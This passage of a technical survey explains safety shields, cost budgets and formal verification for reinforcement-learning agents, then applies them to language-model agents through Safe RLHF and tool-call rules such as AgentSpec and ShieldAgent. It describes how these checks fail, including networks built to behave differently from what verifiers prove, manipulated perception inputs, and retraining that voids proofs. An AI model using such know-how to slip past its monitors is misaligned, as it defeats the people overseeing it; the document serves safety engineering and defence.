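This holds if the starting budget covers the critic's estimate of the lowest achievable cost. The extra term's exact form varies slightly within the paper, but it always grows in proportion to Δ. Errors matter because the shield can repeat them at every step. If the critic wrongly rated B as harmless, the shield would allow B at all four decisions, even with a budget of 0.

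With a cost discount factor of 0.99, the extra term is 200Δ. An error of 0.05 then adds 10 to the bound, which doubles a budget of 10. An engineer can set a smaller budget to leave room for this, but has to know Δ to choose the right margin. Test runs can't reliably reveal Δ, because the largest error may be in a state the agent hasn't visited.

To improve the critic, the program alternates between ordinary training episodes and episodes in which the fallback policy takes over partway through. This lets the critic learn what the fallback policy achieves from states that the main policy reaches. With a finite number of states and enough exploration, the critic's error goes to zero. For neural networks, similar results need much stronger assumptions, and early in training the error may be too large for the bound to be useful.

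### Why the optimality proof covers only deterministic environments

Even a perfect critic doesn't make *ProSh* optimal when actions have uncertain outcomes. The agent chooses how much budget to assign to an action, but a fixed rule divides that budget among the next states, giving each its lowest estimated future cost plus the same surplus.

Suppose the agent in the chain chooses B with a budget of 0.19. B needs 0.1, which leaves a surplus of 0.09. A failed run has an unavoidable cost of 1 but receives a budget of 1.09. A surviving run receives only 0.09, although the known-dynamics shield would give it 0.1. The agent can therefore choose B again with probability at most 0.9, and its best expected reward is 1.81 instead of 1.9.

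In a deterministic environment, each action has only one possible next state, so the surplus does not need to be divided. The optimality theorem applies only to this case. The researchers suggest that a learned function could divide the surplus in other environments, but leave this for later work.

### How ProSh performed

The six Safety Gymnasium tasks are the same as in the section on cost budgets, where five competing algorithms mostly exceeded the limit or earned little reward. This table adds the results for the shielded policy.

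| Task and cost budget | Cost with ProSh | Reward with ProSh |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged cheetah, speed limit (10) | Within budget throughout | Higher than CPO, FOCOPS and PPO-Saute |
| Hopping robot, speed limit (10) | Within budget throughout | Similar to CPO and FOCOPS, lower than PPO-Saute |
| Point robot, circle (10) | Within budget after a few steps | Similar to CPO and FOCOPS, higher than PPO-Saute |
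| Car, circle (10) | Within budget after a few steps | Very slightly lower than CPO and FOCOPS, higher than PPO-Saute |
| Point robot, goal (5) | Average within budget | Lower than CPO and FOCOPS |
| Car, goal (5) | Average within budget, but not with one standard deviation added | Slightly lower than CPO and FOCOPS |

This is a good balance between cost and reward, though the hopping task shows that enforcing a budget on every run can sometimes earn more reward. Average costs of up to 5 or 10 still allow many unsafe steps. The results show that the critics were good enough for these tasks, but the experiments didn't measure Δ, so they don't show what the theorem guaranteed for the trained policies.

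### One safety condition for training and runtime

When training and the shield use different definitions of safety, they can work against each other. For example, a car trained to limit collisions may approach walls faster than its shield allows and trigger an override every time. An engineer can avoid this by using the same safety condition for both.

Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, do this for robot arms. A classical controller computes the basic motor torques, and a learned policy adds a bounded correction. The safety condition uses a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, much like the energy of a pendulum above its resting position. The condition is:

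dV/dt + αV ≤ 0

If this condition always holds, V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt), so the arm approaches its intended movement. A neural network computes V, and the network's structure ensures that V is never negative.

In training, the average violation, max(0, dV/dt + αV), has its own cost budget, which a Lagrange multiplier enforces. At runtime, the shield checks the condition for every torque. The rate dV/dt depends linearly on the torque τ, so the condition takes the form b·τ ≤ c, where b and c follow from the current state. If the proposed torque breaks it, the shield applies the closest one that doesn't:

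τ* = τ − max(0, b·τ − c) · b / ‖b‖²

For one motor with b = 2, c = 3 and a proposed torque of 2, the product is 4, which is 1 too high. The shield lowers the torque by 1 × 2/4 = 0.5, to 1.5. This takes very little computation because the program doesn't have to search for a solution.

The formula becomes unreliable when b is close to zero. With the same excess of 1 and b = 0.01, it would change the torque by 100. At b = 0, the motor can't influence V, so the condition must hold regardless of the torque. Cirrincione and Fagiolini sample states where b is small and reduce α if the condition fails there.

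They tested several versions on a simulated two-joint arm. The table shows the tracking error in radians with a 0.4-kilogram payload, where the learned controller performed best.

| Controller | Normal friction | Fivefold friction |
|---|---|---|
| Classical controller | 0.417 | 0.398 |
| With learned correction, no shield | 0.397 | 0.327 |
| With correction and a shield based on a hand-derived V | 0.397 | 0.327 |
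| With correction and a shield based on the learned V | 0.247 | 0.304 |
| The same, with a margin for model error | 0.443 | 0.452 |

The learned V reduced the error by 41% with normal friction, but the comparison doesn't show how much the shared condition contributed. All versions used the same policy, which had trained with the learned V, and the researchers changed the other components only at test time. This probably put the hand-derived V at a disadvantage. No version had trained without the constraint.

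The improvement was also limited to payloads close to 0.4 kilograms. At 1.5 kilograms with normal friction, the error was 0.879, compared with 0.689 for the classical controller. With no payload, it was 22.1, or several full turns of a joint, compared with 0.5. The researchers trace this instability partly to states where b is close to zero. Switching off the shield in those states reduced the problem but didn't solve it.

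The guarantee also conflicts with performance. The stability theorem allows for errors in the learned dynamics model only if the shield includes a safety margin, but the version with a margin did worse than the classical controller. The margin must be at least the largest model error times the steepest slope of V. The researchers use a conservative bound of 600 on the slope, so the tested margin of 0.5 covers model errors only up to about 0.0008.

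Learning V together with the policy creates another risk. V adapts to the policy that generates its data, and the shield then resists changes in behaviour. In tests on a simulated arm with seven joints, the researchers continued training a partly trained V and policy in nine variants, seven with different reward functions and two with changed friction or a wrong mass in the model. The shield intervened on about 70% of steps in every variant. Training from scratch with a better reward reduced this to 36%, while resuming training with that reward didn't help. The researchers therefore recommend retraining V from scratch whenever the task changes.

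A learned V also needs checking before anyone relies on it. Cirrincione and Fagiolini give a bound based on random samples, but acknowledge that it isn't useful when the state has more than ten dimensions, and the state of their seven-joint arm has 35. For small systems, a network verifier can check such a certificate exactly, as in the cersyve problems described earlier.

### Running the shield only where it is needed

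Some shields take much longer to run than the policy. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this in Particle World, a simulated task where an agent moves past obstacles to a target. With a shield that checked 1,000 logical formulas at every step, computation took 31 to 40 times as long as with the policy alone, although the shield overrode only 5% to 11% of actions.

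The shield still served a purpose. The researchers trained more than 250 agents and selected the five best, none of which collided in 100 test runs. A verifier nevertheless found unsafe behaviour in all five, so removing the shield entirely wasn't an option. Their method removes it only from parts of the input space where a proof shows that the policy is safe:

1. **Splitting.** A program divides the input space into regions and samples each one. It keeps splitting a region until it finds no violations there or decides to treat the whole region as unsafe.
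2. **Verification.** The verifier Marabou tries to prove the property in each region that seems safe. If it finds a counterexample, the region becomes unsafe.
3. **Clustering.** The program merges the unsafe regions, about 60,000 on average in Particle World, into fewer and larger ones. These may include some safe inputs, which costs extra shield calls but doesn't weaken the guarantee.
4. **Simplification.** The program can encode the unsafe regions in a shorter logical formula. This made the lookup slightly slower in the tests, so the measured system left it out.
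5. **Operation.** At each step, the agent checks whether its input lies in an unsafe region and runs the shield only if it does.

For the pump network with a limit of 0.4, the shield would run only at water levels between 0.4 and 0.6.

| | Particle World | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with the shield running | 29% to 45% | 1% to 62% |
| Computing time with the full shield, relative to the policy alone | 31 to 40 times | 4.4 to 4.8 times |
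| Computing time with the selective shield | 13 to 22 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times |
| Time saved compared with the full shield | 41% to 65% | 21% to 71% |

In Particle World, the proofs took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per policy on a computing cluster with 160 processors, while the other preparation steps took minutes. That is a reasonable amount of time for a policy that will be used for a long time. But every change to the network requires new proofs, so the method is a poor fit for a policy that is still learning.

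In the robot navigation experiments, Corsi and colleagues skipped the formal proofs to save time and relied on sampling to identify safe regions. The lowest reported shield use therefore comes from policies with only a statistical guarantee.

The saving is also an average, because the shield takes as long as before whenever the agent enters an unsafe region. A robot that must act every 50 milliseconds still needs a shield that finishes within that time, although the robot may use less energy overall.

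Finally, the proof has to show that the policy obeys the shield's own rule, not just that it avoids immediate danger. In the drone grid, the shield blocks flying east from 1A because the drone could end up in 2A. A proof that the policy never flies the drone directly into the building would not rule out that move. If an engineer relied on such a proof to switch the shield off in 1A, the drone could reach 2A before the shield came back on, and no action there would be certain to keep it safe.

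### Choosing a combination

The engineer's knowledge of the dynamics usually rules out most of the options. If several remain, the kind of harm matters more than computing time in choosing among them, because a faster method is of little use if it limits the wrong quantity.

A shield with a risk budget has to update that budget at every step, so an engineer can't simply switch the shield off in verified regions. The verifier would need the budget as an additional input, and the program would still have to keep track of it. Adding a separate cost budget in training to a model-based shield is easy, and is worth doing for wear, energy use or any other harm that the model leaves out but the cost signal can measure.

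| Knowledge of the dynamics | Kind of harm | Computing limit | Suitable combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| All possible outcomes, but not their probabilities | Failure must never happen | The safety model must be small enough to analyse in advance | A worst-case shield in training and use, with a small penalty for overrides |
| Exact transition probabilities | A small share of runs may fail | Published tests reach about 100,000 states | A shield whose risk budget the policy divides among next states |
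| Exact transition probabilities | The agent must also avoid states with poor prospects | Preparation grows with the length of the formula | A shield for nested requirements |
| Many samples of every action, usually from a simulator | A small share of runs may fail | Each action in each state needs enough samples | A robust shield with a risk budget, at a chosen confidence level |
| Only a cost signal | Harm adds up, and a limit on the average is enough | Ordinary deep reinforcement learning plus a cost critic | *ProSh* with a reduced starting budget, followed by fresh tests of the final policy |
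| Equations of motion with small, bounded errors | The system may become unstable | Very little time per step | A classical controller with a learned correction, and one Lyapunov condition for training and runtime |
| Enough to build a shield, but the shield is slow | Any unsafe action that the network's inputs and outputs can describe | Hours for proofs before use, and a low average load afterwards | A fixed policy with few inputs, proofs by region, and a shield for the remaining regions |

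## Checking the assumptions behind the guarantee

A proof or a shield guarantees that, if certain assumptions hold, the probability of failure does not exceed a stated bound. *Safe Autonomous Agents via Shielding* (Könighofer, 2026) calls an accurate model of the environment shielding's central assumption, but it isn't the only one. An engineer can test most of the assumptions, and a broken one often shows up in the logs.

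### Requirements that don't match

Könighofer and colleagues point out that the shield won't keep the agent out of a state that the model treats as harmless. If a delivery drone's model contains buildings but no power lines, the drone can fly into a power line without the shield overriding any of its actions.

The cost signal, the network proof and the shield can also encode different requirements. Suppose a warehouse robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends within half a metre of a person. A verifier has proved that the robot never accelerates when its front sensor reads less than a metre, and the shield prevents contact. If the robot follows a worker at a constant speed, 30 centimetres behind, it satisfies the proved property and never triggers the shield, but it incurs a cost at every step.

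Even published studies of the same system use different requirements. TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing neural network that helps an aircraft follow the centreline of a taxiway. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) gives Boeing's main requirement as always staying within 1.5 metres of the centreline. *SAVER* (2024) instead tests whether an aircraft that starts 5 metres off the centreline is within 1 metre of it after taxiing for 100 metres. (With noise in the camera images, the aircraft couldn't do this with 90% likelihood.) An aircraft could pass this test despite breaking Boeing's requirement at the start.

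An engineer can find such mismatches by running all the checks on the same logs and listing the steps where their results differ. The best repair is to derive the cost, the property and the shield from one written definition, as Cirrincione and Fagiolini did with their Lyapunov condition. For the warehouse robot, all three would then use the half-metre limit.

If the shared definition omits a harm, all three checks will miss it. It helps to also collect evidence that doesn't depend on the definition, such as bumps recorded by an accelerometer or reports from people who work near the robot.

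### Errors in perception

A shield looks up which actions are safe in the current state, so it needs an accurate estimate of that state. If a camera network places an aircraft on the centreline when it is really near the edge, the shield will apply the rules for the wrong position.

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes TaxiNet, a network that uses each camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A controller steers using these estimates, and the aircraft's new position determines the next image. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) found that the network sometimes mistook other runway markings for the centreline, and that its errors were especially dangerous near the runway's edges.

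Accuracy alone is a poor measure of this danger. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) found that large estimation errors didn't reliably predict which images would lead to a failure, probably because the rest of the system could often correct for them.

One fix is to give the shield a set of possible states instead of a single estimate. The method in *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) tracks every state the system could still be in, and the shield allows only actions that are safe in all of them. This also helps with partial observability, where the sensors don't reveal everything that matters for safety.

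The drawback is that a very unlikely state can block an action just as a likely one can. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) tested an earlier shield of this kind on TaxiNet, and the shield blocked almost every run from the first step.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to leave the least likely states out of the shield's safety check. It calibrates a network on images with known states so that the network outputs a set containing the true state with a chosen probability. The shield allows an action only if it is safe for every state in the set.

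In a simulated taxiing task, a shield that used sets with 95% coverage led to more successful runs than one that relied on single estimates. With coverage of 99% or more, the sets became so large that the shield was very likely to have no action left to allow, leaving the agent stuck.

Scarbro and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the probability of failure over a whole run, but only for perfect perception. If every allowed action has a risk of at most λ and the agent never gets stuck, the probability of failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. For λ = 0.1 and 30 steps, the limit is 0.96, so λ has to be much smaller for the limit to be useful. They leave a similar guarantee for imperfect perception to later work. One obstacle is that they collected the calibration images while the agent acted at random, whereas a shielded policy visits different states.

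### A shield that allows for uncertain perception

Scarbro and Mangal's method starts by measuring how often the network gives each output in each true state. It then puts a Clopper–Pearson interval around each rate to account for the limited data. While the system runs, the shield uses these intervals to calculate a range for the probability that the system is in each state.

In their worked example, an action is safe in only one of two states. Before the latest image, the probability of being in that state is between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then gives an output that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in the safe state and 0.2 to 0.4 in the other. The lowest possible probability of being in the safe state is now:

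(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54

The highest is 0.87. A shield that requires a probability of at least 0.6 blocks the action because the worst case is too low.

The guaranteed probability of staying safe for H steps is (βγ)ᴴ, where β is the required probability that an allowed action is safe in the true state and γ is the probability that a safe action keeps the system in the safe set. With β = 0.95 and γ = 1, the guarantee for 20 steps is only 0.36. Raising it to 0.99 would require β = 0.9995.

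Scarbro and Mangal tested several shields in simulated TaxiNet runs of 20 steps, with 200 runs per setting. For each shield, the table shows the setting with the fewest failures. In the worst-case columns, an optimiser chose from within the intervals the perception error rates that caused the most failures.

| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Failed, worst case | Stuck, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
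| One probability per state | 35.5% | 15.5% | 37.5% | 14.0% |
| Sampled probabilities | 26.5% | 26.5% | 34.5% | 22.0% |
| Full range of probabilities | 25.5% | 21.5% | 27.0% | 34.5% |

Using the full range reduced failures, but a quarter of the runs still failed. The method also requires too much computation for larger problems. It was practical with 16 and 50 states, but not with 82 or 344.

A shield can also avoid failures by hardly letting the agent act. In a refuelling task where the agent can't see whether any fuel is left, the shield with sampled probabilities prevented all failures at its safest setting, but the agent got stuck in every run. Reports on such shields should therefore give both the failure rate and how often the agent gets stuck.

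Frequent stuck states in operation are a warning that perception is too uncertain for the task. Scarbro and colleagues suggest that a stuck agent take another reading, halt or alert a human operator. Perception errors that don't leave the agent stuck are harder to notice, and the engineer needs an independent measurement, such as satellite positioning, to find them.

### Changes in the environment

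Perception that works in one environment may fail in another. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) reports that a network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images in a TaxiNet dataset but only 53.87% of the dark ones.

They then built a separate model of the closed loop for each type of lighting. The table gives the highest probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline within 40 steps, given at least a 0.9 probability that it starts centred and straight.

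| Lighting | Probability of error |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| One model from all images pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for bright light and far too low for darkness. An operator who relied on it might reject a system that works reasonably well by day, or accept a higher risk at night than they intended.

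Watson and colleagues offer a way to combine conditions in any order, provided the engineer knows which ones can occur. Suppose the probability of error is at most ε in each condition, and each condition leaves the system in a good enough state for the next. The probability of error over k periods is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, which is about 0.096 for ε = 0.01 and ten periods. The calculation doesn't cover conditions the engineer left out, such as fog or snow.

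The dynamics can change too. In the drone grid, the model gives gusts a probability of 0.05. If a drone records 12 gusts in 100 moves, an engineer should suspect the model, because 12 or more would occur only about 0.4% of the time if the model were right. More data reduces the sampling error in learned dynamics, but data collected before the wind pattern changed can't correct for the change. The engineer has to collect new data, and the drone should fly more cautiously in the meantime.

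Other agents are harder to model. The ACAS Xu analysis assumed an intruder that flies in a straight line, but a real pilot may turn. Treating every other aircraft as an opponent accounts for every manoeuvre in the model, but it may leave no safe action. Könighofer and colleagues note that a drone may be unable to rule out a collision with aircraft that behave very irregularly. If several agents each have their own shield and only local information, most verification problems become undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case.

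Movement that is impossible in the model, such as a shift in an obstacle modeled as fixed, is one sign that the model is missing an agent. A monitor can detect this movement and trigger the fallback policy, but the first such movement may already cause a collision.

### Acting too late

A correct decision doesn't help if it comes too late. In the earlier example, a car drives at 10 metres per second towards a wall 15 metres away. The shield, which checks every half second, lets the car keep its speed because at the next check it will have exactly the 10 metres it needs to stop. If the shield's next decision is late, the car will have too little room to stop.

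Now suppose the distance measurement is a tenth of a second old when it reaches the shield. The car is 1 metre closer to the wall than the measurement shows, so it has only 9 metres to brake in. It hits the wall at √(10² − 2 × 5 × 9), or about 3.2 metres per second.

To prevent this, the shield must include every delay in its calculation. If the car may keep its speed v for a total of τ seconds before the brakes take effect, it needs a distance of:

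d ≥ vτ + v²/10

Suppose the measurement is 0.1 seconds old, the computation takes 0.05 seconds, the next check is 0.5 seconds away and the brakes need 0.2 seconds to respond. The total delay τ is then 0.85 seconds and the car needs 18.5 metres to stop, so at 15 metres it should already be braking. Checking every 0.1 seconds instead lowers τ to 0.45 seconds and the stopping distance to 14.5 metres.

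These figures have to be worst cases, because a shield that takes 20 milliseconds on average but occasionally 300 will sometimes be late. The longest delay seen in tests isn't necessarily the longest possible. A watchdog timer can trigger the fallback policy if the shield misses its deadline, as long as the fallback can run when the shield's computer is overloaded.

The fallback policy can also start too late. If the system has already left the safe set, braking or landing may reduce the damage, but the original guarantee no longer applies.

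Engineers can use the logs to find timing problems before they cause an accident. The signs to look for are response times close to the deadline and stops that end closer to an obstacle than the shield predicted.

### Retraining after the proof

A proof about a network applies only to the weights it was checked with. The earlier pump network, u = relu(x) − 2 relu(x − 0.5), never outputs more than 0.5, so it stays within the pump's limit of 0.6. Suppose further training raises the weight on relu(x) from 1 to 1.3. The network then outputs 0.65 for a half-full tank and exceeds the limit at water levels between about 0.46 and 0.57. It still meets the limit over almost nine-tenths of the range, so a few tests could easily miss the problem.

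A worst-case shield remains valid after the policy is retrained, but a shield that runs only where a verifier hasn't proved the policy safe does not. It stays off in regions where the proofs apply only to the old network.

Retraining the policy can also change the perception error rate, even if the perception network stays the same. Suppose a camera network is wrong in 0.1% of images near the centreline and 5% of images near the edge. If the old policy spends 1% of its time near the edge, the overall error rate is 0.15%. If the new policy takes corners more tightly and spends 20% of its time there, the error rate rises to 1.08%.

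Scarbro and Mangal avoid this problem by measuring the error rate separately for each state. Those rates stay valid under a new policy, but not if someone retrains the perception network.

The simplest safeguard is to store the proof with a cryptographic hash of the network, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the deployed network has a different hash, the system can refuse to start, or run the full shield at every step until a verifier has checked the new version. This check works for occasional updates, but a policy that keeps learning in use needs the full shield at all times.

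### Manipulated inputs

An attacker can try to cause perception errors at the most dangerous moment, whereas ordinary errors occur whether or not they do harm. A shield doesn't necessarily help, because a manipulated image misleads both the shield and the policy if they use the same camera.

A proof of local robustness offers some protection against small changes to an input. An attacker can still make a larger change, or start from an input that the proof doesn't cover.

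The worst-case columns in the TaxiNet table give some idea of what an attacker could achieve. With the shield that uses the full range of probabilities, failures hardly increased, but the share of stuck runs rose from 21.5% to 34.5%. An attacker who can't cause a crash may therefore still be able to stop the aircraft. A real attacker could do more than this test allowed, because the optimiser had to stay within the measured intervals and couldn't change the error rates during a run.

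The most useful defence is probably to give the shield a different type of sensor from the policy's, such as radar if the policy uses a camera. Disagreement between the two sensors is then a warning sign of an attack, though an ordinary fault can also cause it. The defence fails if the attacker can manipulate both sensors consistently.

### Differences between proved and deployed arithmetic

Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round floating-point numbers after each operation. Because of this rounding, even the order of additions can change the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, which exceeds a limit of 0.6, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6, which is within it.

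*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) gave an early demonstration that floating-point error can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. Jia and Rinard used a verifier for image classifiers that was claimed to be exact. For several standard implementations of the same network, they found images that the implementation misclassified even though the verifier had ruled this out.

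In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) tested eight verifiers, some in several configurations, on networks designed to behave differently in different computing environments. None was sound for the deployed networks. Each missed the harmful behaviour in at least two of the four main test networks.

The accuracy of some of these networks was 98.11% in certain environments and 0.11% in others. Another worked normally in all eight environments the researchers tried, so ordinary testing wouldn't have exposed the problem either.

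These networks were built to mislead verifiers, so the results don't mean that an ordinary network is likely to fail this way. The results matter most to a buyer who accepts a network from an untrusted supplier because it has passed verification. For a network trained in-house, the more realistic concern is an output so close to a limit that rounding pushes it over.

A safety margin can deal with that concern. For example, if an engineer can prove that rounding changes the pump's output by less than 0.01, verifying a limit of 0.59 instead of 0.6 is enough. A guessed margin isn't enough, and Jia and Rinard warn that ad hoc adjustments don't solve the problem.

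The verifier can also model the deployed computation directly. Szász and colleagues show that bound calculations are sound for the deployed network if they follow its exact order of operations, precision and rounding. This requires hardware that always performs the operations in the same order, and many graphics processors don't. Both papers also mention replacing floating-point numbers with simpler number formats whose rounding is easier to control. Szász and colleagues don't offer a verifier that is sound in every environment, and they suspect that finding the worst order of operations is computationally intractable in general.

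Engineers should compare the network's outputs on the verification computer and the deployed one, using the same inputs and the final software settings. A large difference is a clear warning, but agreement on a sample doesn't prove that the outputs will match on other inputs.

### Adding up the remaining risk

Some of these risks can be combined into a single figure. Suppose a shield limits the probability of failure to 0.01 per mission if perception is correct. Also suppose that the camera network estimates the state incorrectly in one frame out of 10,000, and that each mission has 1,000 frames.

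Until the first perception error, a mission unfolds exactly as it would with perfect perception. The probability of failing before any error is therefore at most 0.01. The union bound states that the probability of at least one of several events is no higher than the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. This gives:

P(failure) ≤ 0.01 + 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.11

Perception errors account for 0.1 of the 0.11 total. Halving the shield's limit would lower the total only to 0.105. Reducing the perception error rate to one in 100,000 would lower it to 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02.

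Demonstrating such a low error rate takes a lot of data. If the true rate were one in 100,000, the probability of seeing no errors in n independent frames would be 0.99999ⁿ. This falls to 0.05 at about 300,000 frames, so the engineer needs that many error-free frames to support the claim at 95% confidence. If one error occurs, the requirement rises to about 474,000 frames.

Successive video frames are nearly identical, so they don't count as independent. If only one frame every ten seconds adds new evidence, 300,000 independent frames take 833 hours to record. The frames also have to come from the same conditions as the real missions.

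The union bound can be much too pessimistic because it treats every perception error as a failure. In bright light, TaxiNet gets the heading wrong in 8.75% of images, an average of 3.5 errors in a 40-step run, so the bound exceeds 1 and gives no information. Watson and colleagues traced each error's effects through the closed loop and calculated a failure probability of only 0.030. A closed-loop model is therefore worth the extra work when errors are common but mostly harmless.

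Now suppose the shield's limit of 0.01 comes from a learned environment model and holds with 95% confidence. The total of 0.11 limits the share of missions that fail, while the remaining 5% is the chance that the dataset was misleading, so the two shouldn't be added and reported as a risk of 0.16 per mission. As with the learned shields described earlier, an error caused by a misleading dataset would affect every mission rather than one in 20.

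The sum of 0.16 would apply if the engineer collected a new dataset and built a new shield before each mission. Scarbro and Mangal's theorem instead gives a confidence level for the data and a separate safety probability for each run. The correct statement here is "with 95% confidence, the probability of failure is at most 0.11 per mission".

If the perception error rate also comes from data and has its own 95% confidence level, both limits hold at the same time with at least 90% confidence.

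The calculation leaves out any risk without a reliable rate, such as an attack or a harm missing from the requirement, so a low total is not an estimate of the overall risk.

### What aviation standards require

Aviation already has a standard for this kind of system. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) sets out an architecture for run-time assurance. The designer can surround a complex function with components that keep its behaviour within safe limits, instead of showing at the design stage that the function is safe. ASTM also intends this architecture for off-the-shelf products whose developers didn't follow traditional aerospace standards.

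AI Standards Hub's *ASTM F 3269* describes the standard's requirements for determining the safe boundaries and what the run-time assurance system covers. The system's components must meet the level of design assurance that the aircraft's safety assessment requires. Most of the burden of proof therefore shifts from the learned policy to the shield and its fallback. By the same logic, a camera network that supplies the aircraft's position to the shield deserves as much scrutiny as the shield.

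European rules for machine learning in aviation are still being developed. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the specifications cover systems that assist people (Level 1) or collaborate with them (Level 2). A policy that controls an aircraft without human involvement seems to fall outside these levels. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation.

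In a 2026 paper for aviation regulators, EASA describes AI assurance as evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. For TaxiNet, that domain might be certain taxiways in bright daylight, in which case the evidence would not cover use after dark. EASA also expects robustness testing, performance monitoring, data quality controls, a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment, and configuration control, which means tracking exactly which version of a system is in use. An operator who retrains a network would then know that the old proof applies to an earlier version.

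## Applying the methods to language-model agents

A language model is a policy in the sense used so far, because it maps a text to probabilities over the next piece of text. When it works as an agent, some of its outputs are tool calls, which are instructions that other software carries out, for example to run code or change a booking.

Of the three methods, a cost budget is the easiest to apply to language-model agents, since it needs only a signal that marks harm. Shields can be applied as rules on tool calls, usually without a model of the environment. Proofs about the network can hardly be applied, because a proof needs a precondition that defines the relevant inputs, and nobody can write down which texts amount to a request for dangerous advice, just as nobody can list the pixel values that show a pedestrian.

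### Safe RLHF: a cost budget for harmful answers

Developers often train chat models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a network called the reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training then pushes the policy towards answers that the reward model scores highly. A single score has to cover two aims that can conflict, because a model that refuses every request is harmless but useless. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two aims and turned harmlessness into a constraint:

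1. Annotators label an answer safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They also rank answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
2. A reward model R learns from the helpfulness rankings. It treats the probability that people prefer answer y₁ to y₂ as 1/(1 + e^−(R(y₁) − R(y₂))), so a lead of 2 points means that they prefer y₁ about 88% of the time.
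3. A cost model C learns from the harmlessness rankings in the same way. The safety labels also push its score above 0 for harmful answers and below 0 for safe ones.
4. The Lagrangian method trains the policy to maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0, where the designer chooses d to make the limit stricter or looser.

Dai and colleagues would have preferred to require C ≤ 0 for every answer, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average instead. This is a weaker safeguard here than in the robot tasks, where cost was never negative and a low limit on its average also limited the probability of failure. An answer's cost can be negative, so very safe answers can offset harmful ones. For example, nine harmful answers with a cost of 1 and one safe answer with a cost of −9 have an average cost of 0.

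Dai and colleagues used the method to train Alpaca-7B, a small open model, over three rounds. On their test prompts, the share of answers that human annotators labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human raters also found the final model much more helpful. The researchers tried seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable multiplier. However, from the second round onward they also searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training data, so the constraint alone doesn't explain the improvement. The study covered only single questions and answers, not longer conversations or tool use.

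The cost in this method is a learned estimate. A cost model trained on data from all three rounds misclassified about one test answer in seven, and annotators agreed on harmlessness only about two-thirds of the time. Training also favours answers whose harm the cost model underestimates, so the model may be less accurate on the final policy's answers than on a fixed test set. People directly judged the answers behind the 2.45% figure, which makes it better evidence than a low average cost would be.

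Later work changed most parts of the recipe but kept the separate cost:

- **Expense.** *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF has to train three models, which takes a lot of memory and computation. It builds instead on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reinforcement learning stage.
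- **The multiplier.** *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty.
- **The constraint.** *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors that replace the limit on the average. HC-RLHF gives a high-confidence guarantee, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the model's weights alone and balances reward against cost while the model generates its answer.
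- **Images.** *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that also take images, and reports improvements of about 34% in both safety and helpfulness.

A high-confidence guarantee accounts for sampling error, but it can't correct a cost model that has been trained to score harm incorrectly. Such errors can also spread when a cost model is reused. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still takes its cost signal from a model that Dai's group released, so any harm that model fails to detect also goes unpenalized when the new policy is trained.

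### Rules for tool calls

A budget on average harm is a poor fit for an agent that can delete a database. For such actions, engineers check each tool call before it runs. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, created a small language for writing these checks. One of their examples covers bank transfers:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
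end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule, in this case a planned transfer. The check is a short program that returns true or false, and the exclamation mark means "not". If the recipient isn't a family member, the agent has to wait for the user's approval. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a prepared action or prompt the language model to reconsider.

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) builds a shield for web agents from policy documents. A language model extracts rules from the documents and translates them into temporal logic. Before the agent acts, the shield retrieves the relevant rules and determines which of their conditions are true, mostly by querying other models. Ordinary verification code then checks the rules. The final decision weights them by learned importance, because some of the extracted rules are inaccurate.

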